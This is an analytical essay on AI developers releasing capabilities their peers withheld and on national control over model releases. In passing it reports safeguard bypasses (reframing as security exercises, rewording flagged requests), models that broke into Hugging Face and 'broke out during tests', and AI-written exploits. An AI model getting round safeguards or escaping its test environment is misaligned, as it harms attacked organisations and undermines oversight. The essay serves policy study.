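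## Has one AI developer taken a step its peers had withheld?

AI developers have several times taken steps that their peers had withheld, usually within months. But none of the best-known episodes is a clear example of the unilateralist's curse. No serious harm is known to have come from the episodes in which the developer that went ahead disagreed with its peers mainly about the facts, and the developer also had something to gain in the episodes that caused clear harm.

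### Two graduates published what OpenAI had held back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several convincing paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only a small version. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full model in November.

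Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model the same size as OpenAI's GPT-2 and planned to publish it on 1 July. After talking to OpenAI staff and others, he decided not to, and explained why in an essay called *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He was less concerned about GPT-2 itself than about the precedent. He thought someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and he wanted developers to be able to withhold it without a stranger releasing an equivalent. His model had also turned out to be weaker than OpenAI's.

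Leahy did roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend by letting other people's restraint count against his own wish to publish. His decision delayed the release of a copy by about seven weeks. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which they said took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that withholding the model achieved little because many others could copy it too, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text.

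When OpenAI published the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The graduates had little money at stake, so they seem to have judged the same step differently from OpenAI, and their judgment may have been better. But quiet misuse is hard to detect, and OpenAI had been looking for only nine months.

### Face search, image generators and chatbots

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said in 2011 that the company had built a tool for identifying people from photographs but had withheld it because people might abuse it. Facebook later built one that only its own staff could use, as Kashmir Hill recounts in *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023). Clearview AI, a small New York company, copied billions of photographs from the web without asking permission, and by 2019 it was selling police a tool that could identify people by their faces.

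Clearview argues that its tool helps to solve crimes, and investigators have used it to identify abused children. It also contributed to the wrongful arrest of Randal Reid, who spent six days in jail in Georgia in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. European regulators have fined Clearview more than €90 million for collecting images of people's faces. Google had the skill and the photographs to build such a tool eight years before Clearview did. But unlike Clearview, it had a large business to lose, so different values and private gain explain this case better than different estimates do.

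Stability AI, a London start-up, openly released an image generator in 2022 while OpenAI and Google were restricting access to theirs. In April, OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and admitted users slowly from a waiting list. Google announced a similar system in May but released neither the code nor a public demonstration. On 22 August, four and a half months after DALL-E 2 was shown, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that people could be trusted with the technology and that a few companies shouldn't control it. OpenAI dropped its waiting list five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release.

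The release gave a free tool that anyone could modify to artists and researchers, and also to people who make sexual images of children. In a single month in 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum. It judged over 2,500 of them criminal and realistic enough for British law to treat them like photographs. Offenders relied on open models, which they could retrain and run in private. Mostaque said he acted on his values, but Stability also needed attention, and investors gave it $101 million two months after the release.

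Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, in 2021, but kept both from general release, partly to protect its reputation. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to *The New York Times*, OpenAI's leaders hurried partly because they feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. Google announced its own chatbot in February 2023, and Anthropic released Claude in March.

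This was a race, though perhaps one that began with a mistake. OpenAI feared that other companies would beat it, and it might have hurried less if it had known how much they were holding back. Users have benefited greatly. The main possible harm is the faster competition that followed, and people still disagree about whether that was harmful.

### Anthropic kept its best hacking model for defenders

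On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the unusually secure operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mythos Preview could also write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system.

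More than 40 organisations got access to search their own code and open-source software for flaws. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined Project Glasswing, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, expected other companies to have similar models within six to 18 months. Anthropic was therefore aiming to give defenders a head start, not to prevent others from ever having the ability.

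The defenders used their time to look for flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic's own researchers, reports that Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations recorded in May and found 262% more than the 2025 baseline. But it's unclear how much of this was due to Mythos Preview, because older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much money looking. In curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

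Anthropic soon released most of what it had withheld. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, describes it as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with guardrails that pass risky security questions to a safer model. From then on, Anthropic withheld only the version without the guardrails.

### GPT-5.5 was a smaller step

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview, and at first this looked like a case of one company selling what another had judged too dangerous to sell. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found GPT-5.5 to be among the strongest models it had tested. On the institute's hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that GPT-5.5 was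 the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, succeeding in two of ten attempts.

The two models were less alike than these scores suggest. Epoch AI found that some early comparisons had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that others had used tests too easy to separate the two models. On an index that combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, the finished Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The 90% ranges are wide, at three to 13 months for Mythos Preview and one to five for GPT-5.5, but AISI's later tests also put Mythos Preview ahead. It completed a simulated attack on industrial control systems in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it.

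The terms of release differed too. The public could use GPT-5.5 only with safeguards on and through servers that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI kept a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for organisations that registered, and made it more permissive in June, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted. OpenAI had already been planning a limited release of a Mythos-like model when Anthropic made its announcement. So OpenAI gave the public a weaker model with protections and restricted the stronger one, much as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June. No known disaster followed. Different safeguards and a different model explain this episode, with little need to invoke the curse.

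### Did GLM-5.2 match Mythos at finding bugs?

In mid-June, the Beijing company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Two weeks later, Sivesind's article said the model had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". The evidence for this was weak. The security company Semgrep had tested GLM-5.2 on only one kind of flaw, which lets users of a website see someone else's data by changing an identification number. GLM-5.2 scored about 39%, and Claude Code, Anthropic's public programming tool, scored 32% to 37%. The comparison didn't include Mythos, and Sivesind concedes that nobody had independently checked Z.ai's broader claims.

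AISI ran wider tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. Open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

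AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulations, and a model can stall because of poor planning as well as poor hacking. The simulations also had no human defenders. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached a similar result, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model's hacking skills level with those of Opus 4.6.

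Z.ai had therefore not taken the step that Anthropic withheld in April. It had published GLM-5.2, which was about as capable as a model Anthropic had been selling since February. Unlike Anthropic, Z.ai could not withdraw its model after releasing it. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with either Opus model.

An open model helped at least one victim of a cyberattack. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, guardrails stopped leading American models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence developed against one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos,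 of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Moonshot narrowed the gap further in July with Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. But in a test of 41 browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

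### Z.ai waited two weeks

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights. The model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company wanted about two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners got access. Gabriel Wagner, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights.

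The table gives Z.ai's own figures. The GLM-5.2 scores come from Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, and the Mythos 5 scores from the Reuters report.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Exploits completed in two hours (ExploitGym) | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| Exploits completed in six hours (ExploitGym) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

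The first row is the least informative, though it produced the headlines about a Chinese model matching Mythos. CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw, so it doesn't measure the ability to find new ones, and Epoch AI suspects that the best models have nearly reached its ceiling. The other rows show that GLM is still far behind Mythos but improved quickly. Its score for writing exploits more than doubled in two months, although Z.ai kept the same base model and changed only the later training. Z.ai said the new skills emerged faster than expected, but it had deliberately let the model practise hacking tasks.

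Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the licence requires a security review only for organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model as a service. That rule may restrain a few cloud companies, but it does nothing to stop criminals. Z.ai had planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it admitted that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once they had the weights.

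The extra safeguards don't seem to have worked. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to find fault, but researchers at Epoch AI had a similar experience. GLM-5.3 never refused to help them attack web browsers when they described the work as a security exercise.

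How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld, depends on the measure. Fasano and colleagues write that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". If so, Anthropic's head start lasted just under five months, slightly less than the shortest period Graham had predicted. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer lag. Counting back from August, that lag would put open models level with the leading models from before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind those of the leading closed models.

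Z.ai knew what Anthropic had done and why. It borrowed the idea of giving trusted partners access first, but judged that two weeks were enough. Its argument rested partly on an estimate that small security teams and open-source programmers would gain more from the model than attackers would. It also objected to a few closed companies controlling the best defensive tools, which is closer to a difference in values. Z.ai itself stood to gain too, because open weights are how it wins customers abroad.

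These motives all favoured the same decision, so Z.ai's behaviour so far doesn't show which of them drove it. Anthropic's restraint also wasn't very strong evidence for Z.ai. A company that sells access to closed models has a reason to say open ones are dangerous, so a rival will discount its warnings even when they are sincere.

### How far can open models be blamed for the autumn attacks?

Attacks by people using AI rose sharply in the weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise from September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 notices of break-ins in the first 16 days of October. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate rose at least sevenfold. By late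 October, people were calling the month "Black October", after a run of critical flaws in widely used software such as GitLab.

The timing fits the theory that open models were responsible, and an experiment shows how they could have been. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes in its source code before users receive them. In the meantime, an attacker can read a fix, work out the flaw it corrects and exploit it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 try this on six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, and it succeeded on all six. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and let a web page read files from the computer of anyone who visited it.

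The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, so a beginner couldn't have repeated it for $1,000. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success. The attacks on the newest versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Ament and colleagues don't say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

Their result also complicates the case for Project Glasswing. When defenders find thousands of flaws and publish the fixes, each fix can guide attackers until users install it. Some of the autumn's danger may therefore have come from the defenders' own fixes, combined with an open model good enough to turn them into attacks. Fixing flaws is still better than leaving them, but the defenders' head start helps less if the fixes reach users slowly.

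There is also plenty of evidence against this. The British agency mentioned illegally resold access to other models as well as cheap open ones. It thought the attacks were faster and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen.

Closed models had already helped unskilled criminals. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He claimed the companies had authorised his work. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged a total of ten requests, and he got around those by rewording them. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is a lost cause and that governments should concentrate on making computer systems harder to attack.

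Nobody has published the share of the autumn attacks that used open models. That share would be hard to measure, because a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on a private server leaves no records with Z.ai, while OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own logs. Counts of known cases will therefore tend to understate the role of open models.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, changed his mind a little during October. He had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, since little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he mostly stands by this but admits to being nervous, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs. That seems a fair reading of the evidence up to the end of October, by which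 time the attacks had done real damage but had not brought down public infrastructure.

Even if GLM-5.3 contributed, Z.ai's decision may have mattered for only a short time. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and early results suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of attack. If Z.ai had refused and Moonshot had gone ahead as planned, attackers would have waited about ten more weeks. Defenders could have used that time, but Z.ai could not have delayed attackers much longer on its own.

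### The episodes side by side

| Step, and who withheld it | Who went ahead, and how much later | What followed | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the full GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Two graduates, six months | No strong evidence of misuse | Different estimate |
| Naming strangers from photographs (Google, Facebook) | Clearview AI, about eight years after Google's refusal | Solved crimes, a wrongful arrest, large fines | Different values and private gain |
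| Open access to image generators (OpenAI, Google) | Stability AI, four and a half months | Free creative tools; sexual images of children | Different values and competition |
| Releasing a chatbot (Google, Anthropic) | OpenAI, nearly three years after Meena and some months after Claude | Wide use and faster competition | Competition |
| General access to Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | OpenAI, the same month, with a weaker model | No known disaster | Different model and safeguards |
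| Unrestricted access to Mythos-like hacking skills (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Z.ai, just under five months | Help for defenders; an unknown share of the autumn attacks | Estimates, values and competition together |

The table can't show how often restraint fails, because it includes an episode only if somebody went ahead. If developers had considered 50 dangerous steps and unanimously declined 44 of them, the table would look the same. In the worked example, five developers following the naive rule all hold back from a step worth −1 in 42% of cases. None of those cases would appear in the table, and many would leave no trace at all.

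One refusal to publish did become public. In 2021, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reversed the goal of their drug-discovery software to see what would happen. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers kept the list to themselves, and nobody seems to have published one like it since. Outsiders know about it only because the researchers published a paper in 2022 warning their colleagues that such a list could be made.

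## Can the most permissive country decide for everyone?

One permissive country can decide for everyone if it lets a developer publish a model's weights, because copies cross borders freely. If the model stays on a company's servers, the country that hosts the company has much more control, as the US government showed in June 2026.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors defer to existing institutions, such as laws, when universal deference would lift the curse. A developer that obeys the law no longer relies only on its own estimate of an action's value. But many international matters have no relevant international law, and deferring to national laws then creates a new unilateralist situation between nations, in which the nation that values the action most is the most likely to allow it.

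The most permissive country can decide for everyone even if every country decides well. Suppose each country puts the step worth −1 to a majority vote of a five-expert panel, and each panel wrongly approves it about 3% of the time. If three countries vote independently, the chance that at least one approves the step is 9%. With ten countries it is 27%, and with twenty it is 47%. A single vote among all 100 experts from the twenty countries would almost never approve it. Panels that shared evidence would make fewer independent mistakes, so the real figures would probably be lower.

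Governments also differ in their values, and one may allow a step because its own country gains from it. Races and plain disagreements therefore occur between countries as well as companies.

### How permission crosses a border

The country where a developer trains and tests a model decides what precautions the developer must take there. Other countries have no say in this, but an accident can still reach them over the internet. After the break-ins of summer 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their models had hit any organisations based in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

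Any country can try to keep a model out of its own market. This protects people who would have relied on the model, but it doesn't stop someone abroad from using the model to attack people in that country. A criminal with an account in a permissive country can use the model to break into a hospital's network in a strict one.

Published weights leave a strict country with even less control. It can forbid its companies to build on them, and most companies will obey. But criminals who already break hacking laws will probably ignore a law against downloading a model.

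### Strict markets have little hold over free downloads

Strict rules can spread beyond the country that makes them. Foreign companies follow a large market's rules to keep selling there, and often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the EU's influence on products sold around the world.

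Suppose a developer earns 20 in the EU and would have to spend 5 to meet EU rules. It complies, and if a laxer version for other countries would cost 3 to maintain and bring in only 2 more, it sells the strict version everywhere. Companies can easily vary a hosted model's features by country, so this effect should be strongest for work that can't be done separately for each region, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities.

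Now suppose another developer gives its weights away and earns only 1 in the EU. Leaving the market costs it less than complying, and Europeans can still download the weights from somewhere else. The threat of a fine doesn't change this much. The maximum under the EU's AI Act is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover below €500 million risks at most €15 million. The EU would also struggle to collect from a company with no staff or property in Europe. It has more influence over a developer that publishes weights to attract customers to a paid service, because that developer could lose European sales.

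Developers can escape strict rules by moving to countries with lax ones, but this is hard for frontier developers because they need enormous data centres and specialised staff. Customers can switch suppliers much faster. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that American restrictions on foreigners could lead other countries to avoid depending on American AI and turn to Chinese models instead. Developers in a strict country may therefore lose customers long before any of them relocate.

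### The EU can withdraw a model, but may have no say over a test

The EU has the broadest written powers of the major jurisdictions. Its AI Office started enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, explains that the office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, get access to their models to evaluate them, and order developers to reduce risks. The office can also withdraw a model from the EU market, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company.

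These powers rest on Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. The EU's plan to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems doesn't directly affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The article also cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

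The office's first big case may depend on whether the Act covers accidents during testing. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have contested whether the Act applies, because the models broke out during tests. But Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources similarly argued that the incidents could count as a failure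 to assess risk during internal research.

The text offers some support for both sides. The second reading seems to fit Article 55 better, since a duty to manage the risks of development would do little if it began only after development ended. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so the dates of the tests could matter. If the companies win, the EU will have no authority until a developer offers a model in Europe, and the country that hosts the tests will decide alone how much risk to allow.

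### Washington blocked models without a licensing law

The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rules out mandatory licensing only under its own section on frontier models. Section 5 preserves any authority that other laws already give a federal department, so the Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the order without violating it.

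The government has never published the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

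Reuters obtained the letter, and *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) summarises the Reuters report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to identify software flaws. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well.

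The directive lasted from 12 to 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often.

The episode shows that one strict country may achieve little. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the directive denied foreign intelligence services very little, because they could have used the Chinese model for the same work.

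The US government limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by asking the company to restrict it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request to an American AI company before a model's release. About 20 government-approved companies got access at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company agreed to the request but objected to making such a process the long-term default.

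When the limits ended in July, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than advice. The commitments developers signed in the White House Accord in September are also voluntary.

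It is less clear whether Washington could stop an American developer from publishing weights. Export-control regulations generally exclude published technology and software. The government could try to act before publication. The Fable directive doesn't settle whether that would work, because it concerned access to models on Anthropic's servers.

California and New York have binding laws for frontier developers, but neither state can use them to halt a release. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* explains that both laws require disclosure but not substantive safeguards. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. SB 53 covers risks of at least 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and requires companies only to report what they are doing about them.

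The Trump administration wants to override state rules like these. Its March 2026 policy framework aimed to pre-empt state regulation of frontier AI while discouraging Congress from overseeing it. The Justice Department also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A national rule could prevent the most permissive state from deciding for the other 49, but if it removed state duties without replacing them, it would make the whole country as permissive as that state.

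### Beijing allows open weights, for now

China regulates AI services for its own public more tightly than it regulates model weights that people download abroad. Its main generative AI regulation, from 2023, covers services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service there.

Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could still stop a domestic company from publishing weights, by legal or other means. Webster infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That seems likely, though officials may not have examined each model closely before it came out.

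In a speech in July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness". He also called for keeping AI secure and controllable and for better measures against loss of control. Some observers took the call for openness as a firm commitment to open weights, but Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

Open weights have clearly benefited China. They showed that its developers were closer to American ones than many people had thought, spread Chinese technology around the world, and put pressure on American companies' prices. Webster doubts that officials worry much about dissidents using the models, because identity checks and surveillance make it hard to reach many people online in China unnoticed. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change Beijing's mind.

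If this account is right, China gains from the spread of open models abroad and is fairly well protected at home from one of the dangers. That would give its government a self-interested reason to be permissive, in addition to any mistake it makes about the risks. Better evidence might therefore not persuade it to be stricter, especially evidence of harm to other countries.

Beijing's position could change as the models improve. Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that China "may make the same calculation as the US" once open models become nearly as risky as Mythos. A Chinese developer may also hold back weights for safety reasons, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but Z.ai published them after two weeks.

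The table compares each jurisdiction's powers as of December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Power over a model on company servers | Power over published weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Can withdraw it from the EU market | Can order a withdrawal, but can't recall copies |
| US federal government | Restricted access to two models in June 2026 through export controls | Untested |
| California and New York | Can require disclosure but can't halt a release | The same |
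| China | Regulates services offered to the public in China | Could stop publication, but has allowed it |

### Chinese models are already inside American companies

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees found that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. Companies liked the models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs' examples include Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

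This is almost the Brussels effect in reverse. A Chinese developer's model can become part of American products even if the developer has no office, sales team or licence in the United States. By the time American officials object, many companies may depend on the model. The chairs warn that removing such models would take years.

One proposal is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban could reduce the risks of hidden flaws and dependence on a foreign supplier, and it would be enforceable because government contractors have a lot to lose. It would not stop criminals from using the same weights to attack American computers.

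The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models. This would give companies an alternative, but the two countries with the strongest developers would then both be promoting open weights, each partly because the other was. If Beijing later decided that open models had become too dangerous, American ones might still be available.

A country that can't keep dangerous models out can still make itself harder to attack. The Stimson Center, like Uren, wants governments to concentrate on this. It points out that the US government was tightening access to Mythos while proposing to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of its main civilian cybersecurity agency. Stronger defences would help against hacking no matter which country published the model, but they would do less against other dangers, such as assistance with biological weapons.

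### Few countries can train at the frontier

If only one or two countries can host the training of the most powerful models, other countries' permissive laws may not matter. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) gives strong evidence that few countries can. Epoch estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

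Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, so a training run that takes Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger about 14 months. If other countries are further behind, the United States may be the only country whose permission matters for the largest runs.

This objection is serious because the curse depends heavily on the number of actors. In the example with expert panels, the chance that at least one country wrongly approves the step is 47% with twenty countries and 6% with two. But having few countries helps much less if governments judge badly. If each of the two decides like one naive actor in the worked example, the chance is 29%.

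But developers with much less computing power can still be only months behind. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average in 2026. Developers with fewer chips can combine several sites, train more efficiently, and copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training on its answers. Computing power therefore strongly affects which country reaches a dangerous ability first, but has much less effect on which countries have it a year later.

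Chips give governments something physical to control. Just Security recommends that democratic governments license training runs above a certain size and enforce the rule through the small number of chipmakers and cloud companies. It also cites Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who thinks export controls on chips can delay the problem but not solve it permanently. Chip controls also do little to stop a developer from publishing a model it has already trained.

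### The strictest country can decide too

When a step needs a particular country's consent, that country can block it for everyone. The June directive came from one government, but it switched off Fable 5 for customers on every continent, including those whose governments had no objection to the model. If the step is good, this is the blocking case between countries, and the earlier arithmetic works in reverse. If twenty expert panels must all approve a step worth +1, there is a 47% chance that at least one wrongly refuses.

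Such delays can be expensive. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, the 19 days without Fable 5 took up about a sixth of it. OpenAI complained that the limits on GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems.

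In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The company had received only verbal evidence of the problem. Requiring officials to publish their evidence would help other governments check whether a country was being too strict or too lax.

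Only a country that controls the supply has this much blocking power. If the EU withdrew a hosted model from its market, Europeans would lose access, but everyone else could keep using it.

International agreements face the same difficulty. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it, so one refusal can stop it. An agreement to withhold the most dangerous weights would need only the countries whose developers can build such models. In late 2026, these are mainly the United States and China, and either could block the agreement by refusing to sign.

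## When should a developer defer to its peers?

A developer has the most reason to defer when a step is irreversible and several capable rivals have already considered it and declined. Deferring alone may achieve little, though, because any other developer can still go ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues call their general remedy the principle of conformity. Under this principle, an actor in a unilateralist situation who cares about the common good should become less likely to act alone, or to block a step alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. One way to do this is to reason as the deciding actor, which changes the developer's estimate of the step. A developer can also keep its opinion and change only what it does, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". For example, it can say publicly that its rivals are too cautious and still not release the model.

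Open disagreement is useful to the group. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that when forecasters who rarely agree reach the same answer, that answer deserves extra confidence. If developers copied each other's opinions as well as each other's restraint, their agreement would provide no more evidence than the later choices in an information cascade, where people follow earlier choices instead of their own judgment.

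### Rules that need no agreement

The easiest rule to adopt is to follow existing laws and customs, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone did so. In the early 2000s, after some people feared that two published studies could help in developing biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that is especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on whether to publish them. No law required this, but editors who followed the custom no longer relied only on their own judgment.

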